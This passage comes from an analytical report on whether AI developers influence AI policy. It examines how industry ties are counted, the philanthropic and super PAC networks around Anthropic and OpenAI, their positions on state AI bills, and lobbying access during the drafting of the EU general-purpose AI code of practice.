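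The choice of pool matters just as much. The 400 experts might include specialists in copyright and schools, while the taskforce advises on testing frontier models. Suppose only 150 of the experts work on testing, 50 of those 150 have ties, and all 27 members come from the 150. The expected number of members with ties then rises to 9, and 12 is only about 1.3 standard deviations above that. But if the minister defines a testing expert as someone who has worked at a developer, the definition itself will make ties common in the pool. Researchers should therefore choose the pool and the definition before they count, and ideally show the result for several of each.

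Even the most striking result would show only that the government did not choose people at random. It may have chosen them for technical skill, and developers may employ or fund most of the people who have it. Alternatively, Marlow may have sent the minister a list of names.

### What counts as a tie?

The effect of the definition is just as large in real studies. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a tie if an author had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years. Their results allow at least five answers to the question of how much of this research has industry ties:

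| What counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| An author works for industry | 8% |
| The authors formally declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie is visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records show that an author has a tie | 49% |
| An author, editor or reviewer has a tie (estimate) | 80% |

Only 21 per cent of the individual authors had a known tie to industry, but four-fifths of the papers had one. A single author with a tie is enough to give a paper one, and authors who published often in these journals were much more likely to have ties. Critics and defenders of industry's role could therefore each cite a figure that suits them.

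Studies of AI research vary in the same way. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares Big Tech with the tobacco industry, reviewed articles on AI ethics in *Nature* and *Science*. It found that 59 per cent had at least one author with financial ties to a Big Tech company, according to *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023). The two studies cover different papers and measure different things, since an author can have financial ties to Google without Google funding the article. For computer science professors, *The Grey Hoodie Project* used a broader definition, counting anyone who had ever taken Big Tech money or worked for a Big Tech company.

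Indirect ties are harder to classify. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of how organisations govern AI-generated media, discloses that its author works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit partly funded by companies. It adds that the main corporate funding is for general operations, so that funders have no undue influence on particular programmes. A broad definition of ties would include her and everyone else at the organisation, while a narrow one would leave her out.

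The best study of indirect ties on government committees comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appoints patient and consumer representatives to the committees that advise it on new drugs. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. It counts a tie only if the representative led or repeatedly worked with an advocacy organisation that received money from a drug company in the same year. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative had such a tie. At 11 per cent, the money came from the company whose drug was under review.

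An earlier study found ties of this kind in only 9 per cent of representatives' appearances. Kanter and Mankowitz suggest that their figure is higher because they included more organisations and roles and searched more widely. But part of the gap arises because they counted meetings, most of which had two representatives, rather than individual appearances. Counted by appearance, their figures work out at about 22 per cent.

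Some studies count ties instead of people, which can inflate the result. *Conflicts of interest for members of the US 2020 dietary guidelines* reports that 19 of the 20 members of a US nutrition committee had some relationship with industry. But it counted each tie once for every year in which the member disclosed it, so a five-year grant could count as five conflicts. This makes the total number of conflicts hard to interpret, but doesn't affect the figure of 19 members.

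### What the records miss

Lobbying reports are an obvious first source for measuring these ties. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hall of Mirrors* that US reports list the client, the payment, the topic and the institution lobbied, but not what the lobbyist asked for. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025. That total doesn't show whether the companies agreed with each other or backed rival bills.

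The EU's Transparency Register collects information on the goals and finances of organisations that lobby EU institutions. *David and Goliath* (2019) used it to study lobbying on privacy. The register had more than 12,000 registrants that year, but registration was voluntary. Also in 2019, the European Parliament began to require members in certain key positions to publish their meetings with lobby groups, according to *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023). Unlike most other sources, records of meetings are direct evidence of access, but they leave out calls and chats at conferences.

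The best American source on funding ties is the public tax form on which charitable foundations report every grant above $5,000. The forms identify recipients by name and town instead of by tax number, so researchers can easily confuse two similar charities. The forms also omit whatever a company or its executives give directly. Bertrand and colleagues could match only 532 of 1,397 large companies to a foundation. Commercial databases such as FoundationSearch digitise the forms, so they have the same gaps.

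Donor-advised funds conceal more because the tax form names the charity that runs the fund as the giver, rather than the donor who gave it the money and recommended the recipient. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* tried to relate think tanks' claims about climate change to their funding, including money from Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, which hide the original donors. Combining the funding records with the texts left only 14 observations. A study of a few dozen AI policy groups could easily have the same problem.

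Staff biographies and CVs are often the only source on past jobs, although people choose what to put in them. They can still be much more complete than published declarations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs against public funding data and found that the public data showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. And 42 per cent of the papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests had a tie covered by the journal's rules. Some researchers disclose more than they have to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, reports its team's past and current affiliations with those companies.

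Personal shareholdings are the largest gap in the data on ties in frontier AI. Senior US officials must disclose theirs, but think tank researchers usually don't have to. The amounts can be large, because start-ups often pay staff partly in shares. A former employee of a developer may now work for a charity and still own stock that would lose value under a strict law, but their current job would not reveal the tie. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, counts 12 of the 13 members of the President's council of science advisers as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

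### Existing maps of the AI field

No published network study seems to cover frontier AI policy well. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) comes close in the people it covers, connecting about 60 leading figures to around 40 organisations through jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the centre because more people in the network moved to or from it than any other organisation. But this describes who built the models, not who advised governments. An older company that many people have left would be central in such a network even if nobody there had ever spoken to an official.

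*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is much larger, covering 4,564 researchers and linking any two who wrote a paper together. It excludes the nearly four-fifths of authors who have only one paper in the data. That makes sense for a study of research communities, but in a study of policy it could remove a former minister or lobbyist who wrote one influential report.

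*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) is useful mainly for its written rules on classifying organisations. One rule is to classify the specific body named, not its parent or affiliate. This avoids confusing a chip supplier with its owner, but in a study of influence it would separate a company from the foundation through which it makes grants, unless the researchers also recorded that link.

The volunteer project *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* has a broader list that includes developers, investors, unions, legislators and philanthropies. It aims to show where these groups stand on critical questions about AI, which it says no other public resource does. The project is in beta and also aims to help build a new political alliance, so researchers should check its entries before using them as data.

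### Do tied groups take the same positions?

A tie doesn't show that two organisations agree, or that either one changed its position. *Centrality in the Global Network of Corporate Control* (2016) lists reasons scholars have given for companies sharing directors. They include collusion, but also banks monitoring the firms they invested in, companies wanting a prestigious name on the board, and people advancing their careers. Similarly, a developer might fund a critic to learn from it, and the critic might accept because nobody else would pay for the work.

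Agreement between a funder and a group it funds doesn't show that the money mattered either. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that works to improve access to housing and credit for poor and minority families. The next year, both argued that a proposed mortgage rule would shut people out of home loans. The bank wrote that one provision would leave some borrowers unable to get a loan, and the institute objected to a 20 per cent down payment requirement. Bertrand and colleagues, who describe the case, do not accuse either of deception. The institute campaigns for poor home buyers, so it had an obvious reason of its own to object.

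Their study tests whether cases like this form a pattern. It covers 892 large US companies and 11,002 non-profits that commented on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. A company and a non-profit were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given the non-profit money the year before.

They then used software to compare the wording of the comments. After a recent grant, a non-profit's comment was closer to its donor's by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, a small difference. The researchers also compared each pair with itself at other times, in case companies simply fund groups that always sound like them. This gave a difference of about 6 per cent, but the estimate is much less precise and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Grants made *after* the comments showed no clear effect when tested alone, which is some evidence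 that a lasting affinity doesn't explain the result. In a model with both earlier and later grants, neither effect was generally significant.

Comments with similar wording can also take different positions. To check for this, Bertrand and colleagues scored how negative each comment was, compared the scores within each pair, and found that recent grants made no detectable difference. They conclude that grantees were not using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, which seems right. But the result is also not evidence that grantees moved closer to their donors in tone. The score relies on a list of negative words developed for company filings, so it may be too crude to detect a change of position.

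The study is therefore better evidence that grants affect who comments, and on what, than that they change anyone's opinion. Bertrand and colleagues consider two explanations: non-profits may adjust their comments in return for money, or companies may give money to groups that already agree with them on the rule. Even in the second case, an official who doesn't know about the grant will overestimate how much independent support the company has. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment. That discussion is separate from the binding text, so the similarity shows that the agency gave the company's comment more attention, but not necessarily that it changed the rule.

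Research on climate change also supports a link between funding and content. In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) combined a network of organisations with the texts they produced and concluded that corporate funding influenced the themes of those texts. The network had 4,556 people and 164 organisations, according to Shelton (2015), a Yale University communications officer. But all 164 organisations were sceptical of climate change, so the study can't show whether money made any of them sceptical.

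A similar test is feasible for frontier AI because data on positions already exist. IFP's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) covers requests for the US action plan, and *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analyses what companies, campaigners and others wanted from the AI Act. Researchers would have to add data on each submitter's ties to developers. People who don't know about those ties would then read each submission and record its position on specific questions, such as whether to require outside audits.

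They would also have to compare groups of the same kind. Suppose that 40 groups have a tie to Marlow, of which 30 are free-market think tanks and 10 are consumer groups, and that 80 groups have no tie, of which 20 are think tanks and 60 are consumer groups. If every think tank agrees with Marlow on four of five questions and every consumer group on two, whether or not it has a tie, then the tied groups agree with Marlow on 3.5 questions on average and the untied groups on 2.5. The whole difference comes from the kind of group that Marlow funds. This would count against the idea that Marlow buys opinions, though its money could still matter if some of those think tanks would have closed without it.

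Studies also need to analyze each developer separately. Meta and Anthropic made opposing requests on open model weights, so a study with a single category for "industry ties" might find no effect even if all their grantees followed their funders. Comparing positions before and after a grant would also help, as it did for Bertrand and colleagues. If groups move towards a developer's position after receiving its grant, and groups that will receive one later do not, shared beliefs become a less convincing explanation for their agreement.

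## Do philanthropic and advocacy networks speak for developers?

Critics of developers' influence disagree about which network to worry about. Some say that wealthy donors who fear an AI catastrophe form a single network with the groups they fund and developers such as Anthropic. They say this network pushes governments to focus on extreme risks and to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The funded groups would call themselves critics of the developers, since most of the rules they want would bind developers. Other critics think the philanthropists are a distraction, because technology companies and their investors have far more money and use it to keep regulation light.

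### The philanthropic network

The donor at the centre of this dispute is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017).

Its ties to developers go back to 2017, when it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and one of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. That formal tie ended when he left the board in 2021. The ties to Anthropic are personal and fairly close. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI by 2021 to co-found Anthropic with her brother Dario, its chief executive, and he joined the company himself in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he later moved shares into a non-profit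 vehicle.

Open Philanthropy was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and places them for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in such posts. It said the network pushed officials to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which might benefit the AI companies tied to the network. Fortune (2023), summarising the story, said critics feared that this focus would divert Congress from more immediate problems.

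Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

His worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but the funder was a foundation, and calling it "the industry" assumes without proof that it speaks for developers. Horizon's supporters see it as an answer to the government's shortage of technical staff. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. If so, the programme isn't a route into jobs at developers,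 although it gives people the foundation has funded a lasting presence in government.

A fellow in a Senate office has more access than almost anyone who sends in a comment, but it is harder to say whether fellows changed any bills. A list of placements isn't enough to tell, especially since an office already worried about extreme risks would be more likely to want a fellow who shares the worry. A researcher could compare the bills of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that applied for one and didn't get one.

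### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The strongest claim about the philanthropic network's influence concerns President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. The order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share safety test results.

RAND, a research organisation that does most of its work for the US government, advised on the order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that April to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a critical commentary on Politico's reporting. The grants were a small part of RAND's income but large for research on these subjects.

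Shortly before Biden signed the order, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. The Washington Examiner treats his remark as proof that RAND significantly influenced the policy. Matheny had also once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Matheny's statement to his staff is decent evidence of access, because he knew roughly when the order was coming. It is as weak as Olney's letter about the railroad commission as evidence of influence. The head of a research institute has good reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to confirming what officials already thought. RAND's memos, together with dated drafts of the order, would be much better evidence.

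Even if RAND shaped the order, that would not show that it was acting for developers. The reporting duty fell on developers themselves, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have preferred it to something stricter, and a company that already ran safety tests would have found it easy to comply. But the duty applied only to very large training runs, so it did little to keep small firms out of the market. Capture also has to last, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so the episode could at most be an example of influence.

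When Politico published its reports in 2023, the worry was about quiet influence through salaries and research grants. By 2026, people who wanted stricter AI rules were openly spending tens of millions of dollars on elections. Two developers that Open Philanthropy's critics had linked together were by then associated with opposite sides.

### Company and investor money

Open Philanthropy's grants are fairly easy to trace because it publishes them. Companies don't have to publish what they give to think tanks or pay to trade associations, so a researcher who relies on public records may find more philanthropic ties than commercial ones, even where the commercial ones are larger.

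Some think tanks and advocacy groups have visible ties to technology companies. The Brookings Institution, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, lists large technology companies among its donors. Facebook, now Meta, was a founding funder of the American Edge Project, which argues that strict regulation of American technology companies would help China. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, is a former Google policy executive. None of these ties shows how much money goes to work on frontier AI.

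Campaign spending is better documented. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It wants a single federal framework for AI that overrides stricter state laws. Two former members of Congress launched its main rival, Public First Action, in late 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*. Public First Action is a non-profit that lobbies for AI safeguards and supports its own super PACs. Both networks have an arm that can keep its donors secret.

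| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections) |
| Money announced | $140 million committed | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
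| Backed congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The information on donors to Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings. The June total for Public First comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

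Leading the Future's announced total of $140 million counted commitments, and Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million gift. Citation Needed puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million, excluding the arm that doesn't disclose donors. That figure seems to count $5 million twice, because NOTUS reports that the lead committee passed this sum to Think Big, its arm for Democratic candidates. Outside donors therefore gave the network's super PACs about $76 million.

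Anthropic's share of Public First's funding is also easy to overstate. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. This appears to combine the June total with a second $20 million gift, which Anthropic announced in July. When announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. If Public First kept to that condition and still spent $63 million on elections, it must have raised at least $103 million, and Anthropic's share would be below 40 per cent.

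That is still a very large share for one company. The condition on how the money is used also matters less than it seems to, because money for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a linked super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

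On these figures, the side that wanted stricter rules spent slightly more on the midterms. This counts against the view that industry and investor money overwhelms everyone else, but the figures cover only two networks. Meta planned $65 million for its own committees working on state races, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft give to candidates through corporate committees. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, backed another group, which planned to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Lobbying also continues between elections.

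The money did not reliably buy results either. In the most expensive contest, a New York primary for the House of Representatives, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost. Leading the Future's better record elsewhere is hard to interpret, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

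Some of the candidates it backs don't share its views, either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Support like this may still buy access. NDTV Profit points out that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, so a network that mostly wants Congress to do little can succeed with fewer supporters there.

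By late October, the two networks had together put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) took these figures from the Intercept's analysis of federal records. The Intercept thought the networks had pulled back after seeing how voters felt about data centres and AI. In this case, public opinion seems to have limited the money's influence.

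### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

Filings show no company donations from OpenAI to Leading the Future, and OpenAI says the group is independent. But OpenAI's president is one of the group's largest donors, Andreessen Horowitz holds a stake in OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's global policy chief helped conceive the group. OpenAI also shares the group's main aim, which is to have AI regulated only at the federal level.

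Those ties are stronger than the ones in Politico's 2023 story. Yet OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped his second donation. "OpenAI's position" can therefore mean its official statements, its president's donations or its employees' opinions, which differ.

The same is partly true of Public First and Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the group, it listed their shared priorities: transparency about models, a strong federal framework, controls on chip exports, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also said that these policies were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic. Two former members of Congress had already set up the group to pursue this agenda. The gift can hardly have created the agenda, but it let the group promote it much more widely.

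Amplifying a developer's position matters because an official who doesn't know about the tie between Anthropic and Public First Action may count them as two independent supporters, as with the company grants that Bertrand and colleagues studied. The same could happen with Andreessen Horowitz and Build American AI, the arm of Leading the Future that runs "grassroots" campaigns without naming its donors.

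### Ties as an accusation

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was replying to a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

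A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws but couldn't wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. Amodei also denied wanting to harm start-ups, since they were among the company's most important customers.

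Sacks's charge holds only if Anthropic caused the state laws, the laws hurt start-ups more than large developers, and the public is worse off as a result. Anthropic certainly took part, and Amodei says it also influenced the text, at least on the exemption. But the exemption protects start-ups, which fits poorly with the theory that an established company is using regulation to keep newcomers out.

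The "principally responsible" claim is also hard to believe. Anthropic opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. One mid-sized lobbying operation is unlikely to have produced that margin.

The charge would be stronger if it were about rival developers. If Anthropic was already publishing safety protocols, a duty to publish them would burden it little and might burden a rival more. That would give Anthropic a real commercial advantage, though the rule could still be good for the public. Neither Amodei on his company's motives nor Sacks on regulation is a neutral witness. Sacks is a venture capitalist who invests in the kind of company he says he was protecting.

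OpenAI suspected its critics of a similar arrangement. In August 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Calvin accused the company of legal intimidation, while OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding. *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* (Landymore) cites an NBC News count of at least seven non-profits that received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI.

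The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, OpenAI's leaders seem to have believed that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were behind the criticism. The Decoder reports that Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors because Encode had sided with Musk early on.

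It is fair to ask a group that takes a side in a lawsuit about its funding, but the demands went well beyond that. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, which also received a subpoena, told an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and every congressional office his group had spoken to. He said that the group had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He also said that insurers refused to cover the group after news reports about the subpoena. The investigation was a substantial burden for a small organisation, regardless of what it found.

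Calvin believed the subpoenas were connected to Encode's work on SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a post in which Calvin wrote that he laughed out loud when an OpenAI executive claimed the company had "worked to improve the bill". Kwon replied that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards. PBS noted that a jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, but the verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI sent the subpoenas.

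Sacks and OpenAI both tried to discredit a policy position by tying it to a company. If Musk had paid for Encode's advocacy for SB 53, its arguments would have been no better or worse, but legislators would have had less reason to treat Encode as an independent voice.

### Where they stood on three proposals

If these groups spoke for developers, their positions should match those of the developers they have ties to. Three American proposals provide a rough test. The first is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm. The governor vetoed it. The other two are the ten-year moratorium and SB 53, both from 2025.

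| | SB 1047 | Moratorium on state laws | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | For. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and Encode co-sponsored it | Against (Encode) | For. Encode co-sponsored it |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Against | For |
| OpenAI | Against | Wanted federal rules to override state laws | Says it did not oppose the bill, but asked for changes |
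| Meta | Against | Wanted federal rules to override state laws | Called it a step towards balanced regulation |
| Trade associations | Against (Chamber of Progress, TechNet) | For (NetChoice, US Chamber of Commerce) | Against (Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association) |

The safety groups and Anthropic agreed on the moratorium and SB 53, and nearly agreed on SB 1047. One would expect this if they belonged to one network, so the critics have a point about Anthropic.

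The case that philanthropic and advocacy networks speak for developers in general is weak. Open Philanthropy once funded OpenAI and had one of its leaders on OpenAI's board, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was promoting through its advocacy arm. OpenAI's position ended up close to that of Meta, a competitor with no comparable tie to Open Philanthropy. Both companies had a commercial interest in avoiding fifty sets of state rules. One could answer that OpenAI's tie had lapsed by 2024, but that would reduce the supposed alliance between safety donors and "the developers" to an alliance with one company.

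The groups and Anthropic also disagreed over SB 1047. The sponsors introduced a stronger bill than Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic would not speak favourably of it unless it was narrowed. If the sponsors merely spoke for Anthropic, they would presumably have started with the version it preferred.

Trade associations took harder positions than some of the companies they usually defend. Two associations fought SB 53, while OpenAI says it did not oppose the bill and Meta was mildly positive about it. Tran and colleagues suggested that companies leave legal arguments to their associations. Companies may also leave unpopular opposition to them. Counting only the developers' own statements would therefore understate how much of the industry resisted the bill.

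Three proposals are a very small sample, and they all concern how strictly to regulate large developers, the subject on which Anthropic differs most from its rivals. Their positions look much closer on other subjects. In his statement, Amodei supports the administration's efforts to expand energy supply and says that Anthropic publicly praised the AI Action Plan. Even on state laws, the dispute is narrower than the campaign advertising suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they prefer a federal standard. They disagree about how strict it should be and what states should be allowed to do until Congress passes one.

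Shared beliefs are another obvious explanation for the agreement between Anthropic and the safety groups. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and many people at the safety groups had the same worry. They would probably support similar bills even if no grant had ever passed between them. Because Anthropic and these groups have both ties and shared beliefs, three rows of positions can't show how much each contributed to the agreement.

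The comparison would miss any effect that funders' ties to AI companies have on which demands get funded. Campaigners for a halt to AI development complain that safety-minded funders avoid funding public protest for fear of losing their standing inside the companies. If they are right, a group that would have campaigned to stop Anthropic from training larger models may never have had the money to hire anyone, so it has no position to record.

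## Did developers' access change the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI?

The EU's code of practice is one of the few frontier AI rules for which outsiders can compare several drafts and know who met separately with the drafters. In April 2025 two campaign groups used both kinds of evidence to argue that big technology companies had weakened the code. The final text, published ten weeks later, supports their argument more strongly on copyright than on discrimination.

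### What the code is and who wrote it

The AI Act imposes duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, including frontier developers and many smaller companies. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on a model.

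The Act leaves most of the practical detail open. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a tool to help companies comply while other bodies write technical standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Coded for Privileged Access*, says that negotiators gave in to lobbying during a 36-hour session in December 2023, weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards for copyright and fundamental rights to a voluntary code.

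Calling the code "voluntary" is slightly misleading, because a company that refuses to sign must still find another way to show that it meets the Act's duties. A company that signs can show this by following the code.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts in September 2024 to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

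The first draft came out in November 2024, and comments were due by November 28 (*First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey*, 2024). The second followed on December 19 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) and the third on March 11, 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission had planned to finish in early May but published the final code on July 10, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

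In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned readers not to read too much into any one version. They might not keep a change they had made in response to feedback, and they might have left a passage unchanged only because they hadn't got to it yet. So a difference between two drafts of the code means less than a difference between a government's formal proposal and the law that follows.

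### Who could talk to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl campaign against corporate lobbying, so they had a view before they began their investigation. They relied on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. They reported that over 1,000 parties had expressed interest in taking part, and that the Commission's AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations.

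Model providers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations could attend only the working group meetings and crowded plenaries, where they could not unmute themselves or comment. They submitted written questions through an online platform and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources told the groups that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

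Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free expression campaign group Article 19 said officials told the organisations at that point that "there would only be minor changes possible".

Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobby paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Other organisations did outnumber providers by roughly ten to one. But a hundred organisations may have less contact with a drafter than one company in a workshop if they can only vote on each other's questions.

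European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements. In *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission offered "dedicated workshops" to model providers and to representatives of national governments. For civil society and companies that build on the models, it said only that the chairs planned to invite them to additional workshops.

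Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain defended the Commission better than its spokesman did. He told the two groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Providers would also have to carry out whatever the chairs wrote, so it was fair to ask them in detail whether it would work. Neither point explains why others couldn't see the minutes.

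Access may have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on June 30 that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, is an opinion piece against the companies' demands, but if it is accurate, those companies could object to the near-final wording before others had read it.

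### Two provisions through the drafts

The investigation focused on two provisions that changed between the second draft and the third. The final code changed both again:

| | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Copyright in datasets from third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | A systemic risk that providers had to assess | "Copyright due diligence" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of optional risks | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
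| Final code, July 2025 | Not a compulsory risk, but providers must draw on non-discrimination when they list possible risks | No separate duty |

#### Discrimination

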